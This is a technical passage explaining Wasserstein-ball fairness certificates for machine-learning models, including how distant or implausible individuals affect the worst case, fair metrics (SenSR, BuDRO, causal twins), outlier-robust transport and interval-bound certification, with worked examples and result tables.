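| 0.2 | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.04% | 0.000016% |

At every order, the whole population can move by γ. The order determines how quickly the permitted weight falls beyond that distance.

The limit applies to everyone beyond D taken together. If a model mistreats a thousand kinds of impossible applicant, all 5 units from the data, together they still count for at most 2%. But D measures distance, not plausibility, so the limit doesn't stop an implausible person close to a recorded one from counting heavily.

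Since a local violation is at most 1, the same percentages also limit how much distant people can add to the average. The earlier model has a local violation of 0.02 for every plausible applicant and 0.9 for the child. If every recorded applicant is 5 units from the child and γ = 0.1, the worst average in the ball is 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.88 ≈ 0.038 at p = 1 and 0.02 + 0.0004 × 0.88 ≈ 0.0204 at p = 2. With a violation bound ε of 0.03, the model passes at p = 2 but fails at p = 1, only because of a child who will never apply.

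Unfairness that is far enough away can't cause a failure by itself. If a model treats everyone nearer than D perfectly equally, its worst average is at most (γ/D)^p, which is no more than ε once D reaches γ/ε^(1/p). With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that distance is 2 at p = 1 and about 0.45 at p = 2. A model that is unfair only to people beyond it will pass, however badly it treats them, and to that extent Wicker and colleagues are right. But if the model is also slightly unfair to plausible people, with a local violation of 0.04, the distance rises to 9.6 at p = 1 and 0.98 at p = 2.

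Other kinds of ball treat distant people differently. Total variation distance is also a transport cost, but it counts every move equally, whatever its length (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*). A total variation ball of radius 0.1 would let 10% of the population become three-year-old billionaires. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, criticize a similar feature of balls based on Burg entropy, another measure of how much two distributions differ. In those balls, the weight that can shift to a set of outcomes does not depend on how extreme the outcomes are. A Wasserstein ball is a compromise between these balls and ones that only reweight the recorded people. Anyone can appear in it, but the further they are from the data, the less weight they can have.

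### How far one person can move

If the auditor leaves everyone else in place, moving one of the n recorded people a distance D costs D^p/n, so the furthest she can move that person is

D = n^(1/p) · γ.

With the default radius of 0.1 and the 1,000 people in most of Wicker and colleagues' experiments, one person can move up to 100 units at p = 1 and about 3.2 units at p = 2. With 45,000 people, roughly the size of the Adult dataset, one person can move up to 4,500 units at p = 1 and about 21 at p = 2. But each person then has less weight, and the limit (γ/D)^p on the weight at a given distance D stays the same.

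Wicker and colleagues allowed such long moves in one of their tests, which checked whether their optimization method found the true maximum of their upper bound. They compared the method with an exhaustive search for 50 people and a radius of 0.05. The search considered 500 evenly spaced distances for each person, from 0 to 2.4, and every combination whose average stayed within the radius. A single person could thus move 48 times as far as the radius. Wicker and colleagues calculated the 2.4 as nγ − δ, with δ = 0.1, although their stated constraint allows the full nγ = 2.5. The constraint averages the distances without squaring them, so this test used p = 1, the order that allows distant people the most weight.

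Elsewhere in the appendix, a formula omits the factor 1/n, so it sums the distances that the main text averages. Under this formula, no recorded person could move further than γ, however large n is. That formula may be the source of the idea that unrealistic people drop out, but it contradicts both the main text and the 50-person test.

Part of a person's weight can move farther than n^(1/p) · γ, the limit for a whole person, because a transport plan can split that weight. Each recorded person stands for 1/n of the population, and splitting them means that some of the people they stand for change while the rest stay as they are. At p = 1, a tenth of a person's weight can move ten times as far as all of it. At p = 2, with 1,000 people and γ = 0.1, a whole person can move at most 3.2 units, which is too short to reach a child at distance 5. The auditor can still move 40% of one person's weight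 there, which is the 0.04% in the table.

### Nearby unfairness comes first

An auditor who wants the worst average will often do better by moving people to nearby locations than to distant ones. In the dual form, she moves each recorded person x to the location y that maximizes V(y) − λ · D(x, y)^p, so she favors locations where the violation increases a lot relative to D(x, y)^p.

Suppose the model treats all the recorded applicants fairly but is unfair in two other places. One is a group of plausible applicants 0.5 units from the data, with a local violation of 0.3. The other is the child, 5 units away, with a local violation of 0.9. With γ = 0.1, the two compare as follows:

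| | Plausible applicants | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per unit of cost, p = 1 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Gain per unit of cost, p = 2 | 1.2 | 0.036 |
| Average if the whole budget goes there, p = 1 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| Average if the whole budget goes there, p = 2 | 0.012 | 0.00036 |

The auditor ignores the child at both orders, although the child's violation is three times as large. She would switch to the child only if the violation for the plausible applicants fell below 0.09 at p = 1, or below 0.009 at p = 2. With a much larger radius, she could also move everybody to the nearer place and use the remaining budget to move some of them on to the child.

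The constraint on unrealistic people therefore matters most for the models that are fairest to everybody else. Suppose further training cuts the violation for the plausible applicants from 0.3 to 0.05. At p = 1, the worst average falls from 0.06 to 0.018. All of the remaining 0.018 comes from the child, so developers can't reduce it by treating plausible applicants even better.

A local violation can't exceed 1, so the auditor has no reason to look beyond the nearest place where it equals 1. Moving weight further would use up more of the radius without increasing the violation. If she were measuring an unbounded loss, she might have reason to look for the most extreme person. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) contains an example of such a loss. The only recorded value is 0, and the loss is 0 up to 1 and then rises by one for each further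 unit. With p = 1 and γ = 0.1, moving a hundredth of the weight to 10 gives an average loss of 0.09. Moving a thousandth to 100 uses the same amount of the radius and gives 0.099. As less weight is moved further away, the average approaches 0.1 but never reaches it, so no single distribution is the worst.

Recorded people also differ in their distance from any given outlier. Gao and Kleywegt study a problem of this kind, in which the auditor wants to move as much weight as possible across the boundary of a region. She moves the person nearest the boundary first, then the next nearest, until the budget runs out. Since each person supplies only 1/n of the weight, she often can't reach the limit (γ/D)^p. Suppose one of 1,000 applicants is 5 units from the child and the rest are 10 units away. At p = 1, moving the nearest applicant uses 0.005 of the budget of 0.1. The remaining 0.095 moves another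 0.95% of the population, so the child's weight is 1.05%, compared with a limit of 2%.

The budget may run out partway through moving the last person, so the auditor has to split that person's weight between two locations. Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one person in this way and moves every other recorded person to a single location. It therefore occupies at most n + 1 locations. Earlier proofs, which *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* reviews, allowed up to n + 3 locations and later n + 2.

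To see why one split is enough, suppose the auditor has moved part of Ana's weight and part of Ben's. She can shift a little of the budget from Ana's move to Ben's, or the reverse. The gain and the transport cost are both proportional to the weight moved, so at least one of these shifts does not lower the average. She can keep going in that direction until Ana or Ben has moved completely or not at all.

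The 2023 method never splits anyone, because Wicker and colleagues' optimization problem considers only populations of n equally weighted people. Moving only whole people can understate the worst case but never overstate it. In the earlier example of the step at 1, a single recorded person at 0 can move as a whole only as far as 0.1, where the local violation is 0, but the true worst average is 0.105.

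Ignoring splits causes only a small error for realistic datasets. If the auditor moves all of the one split person's weight to the closer of the two locations, she stays within the budget and lowers the average by at most 1/n. With 1,000 people, the answer is therefore at most 0.001 lower.

### Ruling out long moves altogether

Raising p penalizes long moves more heavily, and in the limit p = ∞ a ball of radius γ excludes any move longer than γ. Kuhn and colleagues define the Wasserstein distance of order ∞ as the length of the longest move, regardless of how much weight makes it, in the plan that keeps this move as short as possible. A child at distance 5 therefore can't appear with any weight in a ball of radius 0.1. The third premise then holds for everyone further than γ from the data. However, Wicker and colleagues allow only whole-number orders, so their definition doesn't include this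 case.

At p = ∞, people no longer share a budget, so the auditor can deal with each of them separately. She finds the largest local violation within γ of each recorded person and averages the results. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) makes the equivalent point about adversarial attacks, which are small changes to inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. At p = ∞, attacking the whole distribution amounts to attacking each input separately, whereas for finite p the attack on the distribution is strictly stronger.

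The drawback of a higher p is a weaker guarantee at the same radius. The Wasserstein distance between two populations never falls as p rises, so each ball contains all the balls of the same radius and higher order. For the step at 1, the worst average falls from 0.105 at p = 1 to 0.011 at p = 2 and 0 at p = ∞. At p = ∞, it stays at 0 for any radius below 0.95 and then jumps to 1, so a developer who used p = ∞ with a radius of 0.9 would have no warning of the problem just beyond that radius.

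A ball of order ∞ can also exclude ordinary changes in a population unless its radius is large. Suppose applicants form two tight clusters 4 units apart, such as employees and the self-employed, with half of the applicants in each, and that in another state the split is 51 to 49. Turning one population into the other means moving 1% of the weight a distance of 4. The Wasserstein distance is 0.04 at p = 1 and 0.4 at p = 2, but 4 at p = ∞. To cover a change of one percentage point, the developer would need a ball in which every applicant can move 4 units. Similarly, if one real applicant in a million is further than γ from everyone in the data, the whole new population is outside the ball and the guarantee no longer applies to it.

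It can therefore be misleading to compare orders at a fixed radius, as in the earlier table. If the developer wants to cover the change from 50–50 to 51–49, each order needs a different radius:

| Order | Radius needed | Largest weight 2 units or more from the data | Largest weight 5 units or more from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.64% |
| 4 | 1.26 | 16% | 0.41% |
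| ∞ | 4 | 100% | 0% |

Going from p = 1 to p = 2 now reduces the child's maximum weight only from 0.8% to 0.64%, and it doubles the maximum weight of people 2 units away. Higher orders work better when the developer expects everyone to change a little. For example, if every applicant's income rises by 0.1 units, the radius needed is 0.1 at every order, so a higher p reduces the maximum weight of distant people without excluding the new population.

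## How the choice of distance can create implausible people

The limits on how much an unrealistic individual can count all depend on D, the distance between that individual and the recorded people, so the radius has no meaning until that distance is defined. At p = 1 and γ = 0.1, a child 5 units from the data can make up at most 2% of a population in the ball. If D is defined so that the same child is 0.1 units away, the limit is 100%. If the child is at distance 0, even a ball of radius 0 contains populations made up entirely of such children.

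Even ordinary straight-line distance can place an impossible person closer to a real person than another real person is. Datasets usually store a category such as husband or wife as one column per option, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A husband is then (1, 0) and a wife is (0, 1), and the two are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Someone who is half husband and half wife, at (½, ½), is only 0.71 from each. At p = 1 and γ = 0.1, an auditor can therefore turn up to 7% of a population of husbands into wives, but up to 14% into these impossible people.

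### Free moves along sensitive directions

Fair metrics add a bigger problem because they are designed to ignore some differences. SenSR's metric counts movement along the sensitive directions as zero distance, so the auditor can move a data point as far as she likes along them without using any of her comparison budget b.

For the Adult dataset, Yurochkin and colleagues use three sensitive directions. The first changes only sex, and the second changes only race. To get the third, they train a logistic regression to predict people's sex from their other features and use its weights as the direction. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) builds the same metric and finds that the regression predicts sex correctly for nearly 80% of people. The regression gives comparatively large weights to the columns for husband and wife.

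A move along the learned direction has length 0 under the fair metric, however many steps it takes, and it changes many features at once in fixed proportions. Suppose each step lowers "husband" by 1, raises "wife" by 1 and takes 6 hours off the working week. One step turns a husband who works 40 hours into a wife who works 34, which is a reasonable comparison. Ten steps turn him into someone with −9 in the husband column and 10 in the wife column, who works −20 hours a week.

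The settings that Yurochkin and colleagues used on Adult suggest that long moves of this kind occurred in training. Their budget was 0.001, so if everybody moved equally far in the directions that count toward the distance, each person could move only √0.001 ≈ 0.03 units. But the search along the sensitive directions used a step size of 10, which is 100,000 times the step size for the other moves. Sex takes only the values 0 and 1 in this dataset, so a single step of about 10 units ends far outside the range. They report that large steps along sensitive directions did not seem to hurt, whereas steps that were too small could stop the method from reducing unfairness. Their theorems assume a bounded feature space, but many combinations of values are impossible even when each feature stays within its range.

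Li, Xia and Liu (2022), in *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness*, object to this style of training. They point out that if age is the sensitive attribute, the search can produce a child of 5 or 10 with a doctorate or an income of $80,000. It can also produce someone with half a bachelor's degree and half a doctorate. They argue that training on such people distorts the model and worsens the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

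How much harm this does depends on the model. If a linear model gives the same score after one step along a direction, it also gives the same score after ten, so including the impossible person adds no further constraint. A neural network's score can stay the same after one step but change after ten. Training then adjusts the network to correct its scores for impossible people, which may make its scores worse for real applicants. SenSR lowered balanced accuracy on Adult by four percentage points, but no experiment shows how much of that drop came from including impossible people.

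The 2023 definition avoids part of the problem, because Wicker and colleagues measure changes in the population with an ordinary norm, which gives every change a positive distance. But the local violation V(x) still compares x with everyone within δ under the fair metric. For one dataset, Vargo and colleagues treat age as a protected attribute and use a metric that ignores it. Under that metric, a 40-year-old billionaire in the data is at distance 0 from an otherwise identical three-year-old. If the model scores the child differently, the 40-year-old has a large local violation. The limit (γ/D)^p doesn't help, because it restricts the weight of x, not the choice of comparison person. The three-year-old can therefore cause a failure even at γ = 0, unless the developer also limits who may serve as a comparison.

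### Searching only among recorded people

Vargo and colleagues avoid impossible people by letting the auditor change a recorded person's features only to those of another recorded person. As in SenSR, each person keeps their own label.

The original reason for using a finite list of destinations was to handle decision trees. Gradient boosting, which often works well on tables of data, builds a model from many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A tree's output is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries, so SenSR's search has no gradient to follow. With a finite list, the auditor only needs the model's loss at each destination.

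Let Π_ij be the weight she moves from person j to the features of person i. Let C_ij be the squared fair-metric distance between them, and let R_ij be the loss when the model scores i's features against j's label. The auditor's problem is then a linear program:

maximize the sum of R_ij · Π_ij,

where the sum of C_ij · Π_ij is at most b, no Π_ij is negative, and the weights leaving each person j add up to 1/n.

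Suppose three borrowers all repaid their loans. The model's loss is 0.1 for Dana, 0.4 for Eli and 1.0 for Fay, so the average is 0.5. Dana and Eli differ only in sex, so the distance between them is 0, and Fay is at a squared distance of 0.5 from both. The auditor first gives Dana Eli's features, which uses none of her budget and raises the average to 0.6. With a budget of 0.1, she can then move 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of the total weight to Fay's features. This adds 0.2 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.12, so the worst case is 0.72. In SenSR's unrestricted search, she could also have tried a sex value of 10 and perhaps found a much higher loss.

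Adult's training set has 36,177 people, so the linear program has about 1.3 billion variables. As in SenSR, the dual form reduces the problem to a search for a single number, the penalty per unit of transport cost. After finding a good value, the method, which Vargo and colleagues call BuDRO, gives each person the recorded features that maximize the loss minus the penalty. It then fits the next tree to the reweighted data and repeats the process.

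The BuDRO paper acknowledges that, because of this restriction, BuDRO won't detect when a model treats two similar kinds of people differently if only one kind appears in the training data. The paper proves that the restricted worst case approaches the unrestricted one as the data grow, but the proof assumes that every small region of the input space has some minimum probability of containing a person. The theorem therefore applies only if the input space already excludes unrealistic individuals. Convergence can also be extremely slow. One error term shrinks like n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the space to cover, so with d = 10, halving the term takes about a million times as much data. However, d may be smaller than the number of features, because the fair metric ignores some variation.

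The researchers tested BuDRO on Adult and two other datasets. German Credit covers 1,000 people whom the model must classify as good or bad credit risks, with age as the protected attribute. In COMPAS, the model must predict which criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. The consistency scores are the share of people whose prediction stays the same when the researchers change the feature in brackets.

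| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Ordinary boosting | 72.3% | 0.920 (personal status) |
| German Credit | BuDRO | 71.5% | 0.974 (personal status) |
| Adult | Ordinary boosting | 84.4% | 0.942 (spouse), 0.913 (sex and race) |
| Adult | BuDRO | 81.5% | 0.944 (spouse), 0.957 (sex and race) |
| COMPAS | Ordinary boosting | 67.7% | 0.944 (sex), 0.981 (race) |
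| COMPAS | BuDRO | 65.2% | 1.000 (sex), 1.000 (race) |

The accuracies are balanced accuracies except for COMPAS. On COMPAS, BuDRO's predictions did not depend on sex or race. On Adult, spouse consistency hardly changed, because ordinary boosted trees already scored higher on it than SenSR's network did. BuDRO's balanced accuracy on Adult was 2.6 percentage points above SenSR's, but much of that lead comes from the trees, which were also more accurate than the network under ordinary training. The lead is therefore weaker evidence for searching only among real people than its size suggests. Compared with ordinary training of the same kind of model, BuDRO lost 2.9 points and SenSR lost 4.0.

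Li and colleagues propose a method that falls between the two searches. They train a generator to take a recorded person and a new value of the sensitive attribute, and produce a comparable person who resembles those in the data. A second network learns to distinguish generated people from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic combinations of features. A final filter keeps only generated people who are comparable to the original, meaning that they have the same label, differ in at most a set number of categories and are close on every numerical feature. The generated people can join the training data or serve as the destinations in a SenSR-style search. In their experiments, this reduced individual unfairness with little or no loss of predictive performance. The method can fill gaps between recorded people that BuDRO leaves open, but whether the new people are realistic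 depends on how well the generator has learned the data.

### Fixing the totals

Another approach restricts the population as a whole instead of individuals. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) trains a logistic regression to be fair to groups over a Wasserstein ball of order 1. It considers only the distributions in the ball where each combination of sensitive attribute and label has the same share as in the data. If women who repaid make up 20% of the records, they make up 20% of every population the auditor may consider. Unlike in SenSR, changing someone's sensitive attribute also adds to the distance. The developer sets how much it adds according to how far she trusts the recorded attribute, and she can make it infinite.

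Taskesen and colleagues cite earlier work finding that fixing such totals, known as marginals, removes unrealistic distributions from the ball and often improves the classifier. But removing unrealistic distributions can still leave unrealistic individuals. Their own constraint fixes the sensitive attribute and the label but not the other features, so the auditor can't turn everybody into a woman who defaulted but can still turn somebody into a billionaire.

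Fixing the marginals of the features would do more. If the ages in every population must match the recorded ages, and no recorded applicant is three, then the three-year-old can't appear. But the auditor can still recombine recorded values. Suppose the data contain a 25-year-old who works 60 hours a week and a 90-year-old who doesn't work. If she swaps their hours, both marginals stay the same, but the population now contains a 90-year-old who works 60 hours a week. To prevent this, the developer would have to fix the joint distribution of age and hours, and of every other group of features that can form an implausible combination.

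Each extra constraint also removes real populations from the ball. North Carolina's applicants are unlikely to have the same age distribution as California's, so a ball that fixes this distribution would exclude the population the developer wanted to cover. Marginal constraints make sense for quantities she knows will stay the same, or whose values in the new population she can look up in a census.

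### Moving people through a causal model

Swapping one feature and leaving the rest unchanged can produce an unlikely person. Vargo and colleagues, who use such swaps to evaluate BuDRO, concede in a footnote that it's debatable whether changing only someone's sex gives an equivalent individual. Ehyaei and colleagues replace the swap with a counterfactual, the person a causal model predicts would have resulted if the sensitive attribute had been different from the start.

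Their example has three features: gender G, education E and income I. G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and the other two are on standardized scales. The causal model is:

E = G + U_E

I = G + 2E + U_I

U_E and U_I stand for everything else that affects education and income, which they describe as a person's intrinsic talents. Take a man with education 1 and income 1, written (M, 1, 1). To find his counterfactual as a woman:

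1. Solve for his talents. U_E = 1 − 1 = 0, and U_I = 1 − 1 − 2 × 1 = −2.
2. Set G to 0 and keep the talents.
3. Recompute the features. E = 0 + 0 = 0, and I = 0 + 2 × 0 − 2 = −2.

The result, called his twin, is (F, 0, −2). In this model, being a man raises education by 1 and income by 3, of which 2 comes through education, so his twin has neither advantage. A plain distance that ignores gender and adds the differences in education and income puts them |1 − 0| + |1 − (−2)| = 4 units apart. The causal distance also ignores gender but compares their talents, which are the same, so it puts them 0 units apart.

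| Person compared with (M, 1, 1) | Plain distance | Causal distance |
|---|---|---|
| (F, 0, −2), his twin | 4 | 0 |
| (F, 1, 1), only gender changed | 0 | 2 |
| (M, 1.05, 1.1), slightly more talent for education | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Who counts as comparable to him depends on which of the two distances is used. A woman with the same education and income had to overcome a disadvantage to reach them, so under the causal model she has more talent than he does and is 2 units away from him.

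Zero-distance moves are also much more limited here than in SenSR. A man has exactly one twin of the other gender, so the auditor can't continue along the same line to a gender value of 10. However, people with extreme talents can still appear with a small weight under the causal distance. If the sensitive attribute is age, the developer must specify which ages are possible, or a twin aged three will also be at distance zero.

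Whether the twin is the right comparison is partly a moral question. A lender who adopts this metric must treat (F, 0, −2) like (M, 1, 1), although her income is three units lower and she may find it harder to repay. Some people will see this as correcting for past discrimination, and others as ignoring a relevant difference.

Ehyaei and colleagues tested their method on Adult and COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute. For Adult, they assumed that sex, age, country and marital status influence education, and that all five influence weekly hours. For COMPAS, they assumed that sex, age and race influence the number of prior offences. They fitted linear equations to these relations and trained logistic regressions. The unfair area below is the measure described earlier, using distances from the causal model.

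| | Adult, ordinary | Adult, causal | COMPAS, ordinary | COMPAS, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 73% | 68% | 66% |
| Unfair area, distance 0.05 | 5% | 4% | 26% | 5% |
| Unfair area, distance 0.01 | 2% | 1% | 23% | 2% |
| Prediction differs for a twin | 2% | 0% | 22% | 1% |

The COMPAS result is impressive. Ordinary training gave 22% of defendants a different prediction from their twin, and the causal method cut this to 1% while losing two percentage points of accuracy. The Adult result is much weaker. There was little unfairness to remove, and accuracy fell by six points, which the paper calls slight but I would not. About 75% of people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so a model that predicts a low income for everybody would be right about 75% of the time and have an unfair area of 0. If the paper's version of the data has the usual mix of incomes, that trivial model has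 higher accuracy and a smaller unfair area than the paper's model.

The main drawback of the approach is that somebody must supply the causal model. The method assumes that the unexplained part of each feature is added to the rest, and that no hidden factor influences several features at once. If an analyst wrongly believes that gender affects neither education nor income, she will treat (F, 1, 1) as the man's twin, although the true model places that woman 2 units away from him. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that errors from estimating the equations shrink as the data grow, but their proof still assumes that the unexplained parts are additive. They suspect that their linear model fits the Adult dataset poorly, because their method did slightly worse there than ordinary training on a test that changed only the non-sensitive features. The unfair area depends on the same fitted model, so a mistake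 in that model would distort both the training and the test.

### Errors in the recorded data

Implausible people can come from the data as well as from the auditor's moves. For example, a clerk might type an age of 3 instead of 33. Restricting the search to recorded people doesn't exclude this record, so the auditor can still give other applicants its features.

Such a record also shifts the centre of the ball. If one of 1,000 records is wrong by 100 units at p = 1, or by 3.2 units at p = 2, the centre can move by the whole default radius. The correct data may then lie at the edge of the ball or outside it, even if the population has not changed.

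Under the 2023 definition, if 1% of the records are wrong, the worst average is off by at most 0.01, however large the errors are. To see why, suppose one of n records is wrong. The auditor can follow any plan she has for the correct data on the faulty data too, leaving the wrong record where it is. This requires no more movement, and because a local violation lies between 0 and 1, it changes the average by at most 1/n. The same argument works in reverse. SenSR has no such protection when its loss is unbounded. A single record with a loss of 500 adds 0.5 to the average over 1,000 people, and training will adjust the model to reduce it.

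Some versions of the Wasserstein distance tolerate bad records. The version in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2021) removes a set share of the weight from each distribution before measuring the distance between them. If the share is 0.1% and one record in 1,000 is wrong, the distance between the faulty data and the correct data is 0. A follow-up, *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023), studies how to recover the true distribution when an adversary may have altered a fixed fraction of the records in any way.

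This distance ignores the set share of the data so that impossible people can be left out, but it also ignores the same share of the auditor's distribution. The auditor can therefore put that share of the population anywhere without adding to the distance, so the ball can include impossible people. If the share is 1%, then 1% of the population can be three-year-old billionaires, no matter how far they are from the data. These methods also can't distinguish a typing error from a genuine applicant with very unusual features, because both are far from everyone else.

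*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) uses a related idea, partial transport, to choose decisions that hold up both when some records are corrupt and when the population later shifts. But *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that for orders below 2, this formulation fails even at estimating an average from partly corrupted data. The solution can remain sensitive to outliers in the training set even when the population doesn't shift. A simpler option for a developer who only needs to bound the average local violation is to estimate the largest share of records that might be wrong and add that share to her certificate.

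## Certifying the property for a neural network

A certificate has to cap the average local violation for every population in the ball. Finding the exact worst case for a neural network is NP-hard even with a single recorded person, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Wicker and colleagues therefore compute two numbers that are easier to find, one intended to lie above the true worst case and one below it. The upper number is the certificate. To get it, they draw a box around each recorded person, which should contain everyone similar to that person, and work out how much the network's output can vary inside it. They then enlarge the boxes to allow for changes in the population.

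### A box around each person

The method assumes a fair metric of the Mahalanobis type:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x′)).

The matrix S determines how far each feature, or combination of features, can change before two people stop being similar. The people within δ of x fill an ellipsoid. This shape is awkward to follow through a network, so Wicker and colleagues enclose it in a box with sides parallel to the feature axes. In the box, feature i ranges from xᵢ − δ√Sᵢᵢ to xᵢ + δ√Sᵢᵢ, where Sᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of S.

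The box contains the whole ellipse because √Sᵢᵢ is the most that feature i can change at a fair distance of 1. For example, if the diagonal entries of S are 4 for income and 1 for savings, and δ = 0.1, the box allows income to change by up to 0.2 and savings by up to 0.1.

The corners of the box contain people who are not similar to x. With two features on equal scales, the similar people fill 79% of the box. With ten features, they fill 0.25%. With 40 features, as in one common version of the Adult dataset, they fill a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻²¹. These figures exaggerate the loss of precision, which depends on how much the output varies. For a linear score that depends equally on 40 features, the box overstates the largest change in output by a factor of √40, or about 6.3.

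### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation then passes the box through the network one layer at a time. For each neuron, it calculates the lowest and highest values that any input in the box could produce.

Take a network with two inputs, income and savings, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, income + savings)

h₂ = max(0, income − savings)

f = 0.5 + 0.1 × (h₁ − h₂)

Gina has income 2 and savings 1, so h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and her output is 0.7. Let the fair metric be ordinary distance and δ = 0.1. The centre of each interval passes through the layer as usual. The half-widths add up regardless of the signs of the weights, because each input could be at whichever end of its interval is worse.

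| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Savings | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| h₁ | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Output | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

The bound on Gina's local violation is 0.08, the full width of the output interval, but her true local violation is 0.02. Near Gina, income cancels out of h₁ − h₂, so the output is 0.5 + 0.2 × savings and can change by at most 0.02.

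The bound is four times too high because two simplifications each double it. The calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same income. To get an output of 0.74, Gina's income would have to be 2.1 for one neuron and 1.9 for the other. The bound is also the full width of the output interval, while the local violation is measured from Gina's own output. If Gina's record were fixed, one could use the larger distance from 0.7 to an end of the interval, which is 0.04. The full width is necessary once her record can change, because the method must then compare two people who may both differ from the recorded Gina.

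### Sharing out the radius

Write B(x, r) for the width of the output interval when the box around x has size r instead of δ. If an auditor moves a recorded person by φ and then looks for a comparable person within δ, both of the people she compares should lie in the box of size δ + φ. The certificate is therefore

the maximum of the average of B(xᵢ, δ + φᵢ), over all φᵢ ≥ 0 for which the average of φᵢ^p is at most γ^p.

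This replaces a search over where everybody goes with a search over how far they go, which needs only one number per person.

Suppose the data contain Gina and Hugo, who has income 1 and savings 3. The second neuron is inactive for Hugo, so his output interval is narrower. For the values of r used here, B is 0.8r for Gina and 0.4r for Hugo. With γ = 0.1 and p = 1, their two moves can total at most 0.2. Splitting this equally gives an average of (0.16 + 0.08)/2 = 0.12. Assigning it all to Gina gives (0.24 + 0.04)/2 = 0.14, which is the maximum and so is the certificate.

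The true worst average is about 0.017, so the certificate is eight times too high. Loose intervals explain part of the gap, but the enlarged box also adds a comparison that the definition deliberately excludes. The box contains both the recorded Gina and a Gina with more savings, and the certificate includes the difference between their outputs as unfairness. The ramp discussed earlier shows the same effect with tight intervals. Its true violation is 0.05 at every radius, but its certificate is 0.15 at p = 1 and γ = 0.1.

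Useful models can't avoid this. Suppose a lender's model must give two kinds of applicant outputs that differ by 0.8, and the box of size 1 around every recorded person contains both kinds. With δ = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and p = 1, the certificate can't fall much below 0.8 × 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.084, even if the model treats all similar people almost identically. At p = 2, the figure is about 0.009.

The enlarged box also gives unrealistic people more influence than the definition does. A box large enough to include a three-year-old billionaire also includes everyone else within the same range, and the bound compares the most extreme outputs in the box, even if the people who receive them are dissimilar or could not exist.

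### A lower bound by gradient search

To get the lower number, Wicker and colleagues search for an actual population that the model treats badly. An inner search starts from a person and repeatedly adjusts a comparison person's features in the direction that widens the gap between the model's outputs for the two. An outer search moves the recorded people towards feature values where the gap is larger. If the moves exceed the radius, a correction scales them back.

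A gradient search can get stuck and miss the worst case, but any population it finds is evidence of a real failure. An auditor can list the people in that population, the people they are compared with, and the model's outputs for both. If the value from the search exceeds ε, the model has failed. If the certificate is at most ε and its proof holds, the model has passed. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

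The inner search should stay inside the ellipse. As Wicker and colleagues describe it, the search explores the whole box, including corners that contain people who aren't similar. Near Hugo, the output is 0.5 + 0.1 × (income + savings). At the corner of his box where both features are 0.1 higher, the output is 0.02 higher, but that corner is 0.14 away from him, beyond the tolerance of 0.1. The search can therefore return a "lower bound" of 0.02 when the largest change among similar people is only 0.014.

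### What makes the method fast

The interval calculation takes about as much computing as running the network twice. An earlier method by Benussi and colleagues certifies global individual fairness using mixed-integer linear programming, an optimization technique in which some variables can take any value and others only whole numbers.

Their program treats both members of a pair as unknowns that can lie anywhere in the input space. It encloses each curved function in the network between straight segments and uses whole-number variables to record which segment applies. With 32 grid points per function, the approximation error is about 0.00001. A solver then searches for the similar pair with the largest output gap. At every stage it has a proven upper bound on that gap and the largest gap found so far, so it can stop early and still return a valid upper bound. But in the worst case, the time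 to reach the exact answer grows exponentially with the number of variables.

*CertiFair* describes another global verifier, which either proves that all similar people receive the same classification or returns a pair who don't. Benussi and colleagues' method can certify networks much larger than the few dozen hidden neurons that Wicker and colleagues give as the limit for both methods. Benussi and colleagues report non-trivial ceilings for networks with two layers of up to 2,048 neurons each, with the solver limited to three minutes. The ceilings rose with network size, probably because the solver had less time to tighten them.

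Training is where the older method becomes slow:

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | SenSR | Mixed-integer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 + 16 | 5 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Adult | 8 | 17 seconds | 2 hours |
| Adult | 64 | 22 seconds | 5 hours |
| Adult | 16 + 16 | 22 seconds | 5.9 hours |
| Credit | 16 + 16 | 9 seconds | 11.8 hours |

Wicker and colleagues report that training with their interval bounds on a consumer laptop never took longer than five minutes, even for networks with more than 4,000 neurons.

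These training times don't support their explanation that the older method is slow because it is global. During training, Benussi and colleagues fix one member of each pair at a recorded person and solve only for the other, so the hours in the table went on local problems around real people, not on a global search that included unrealistic ones. The newer method trains faster because it replaces a precise solver with rough intervals. Leaving distant people out helps indirectly, because intervals are informative only for small boxes. A single box around the whole input space would usually give a bound close to 1.

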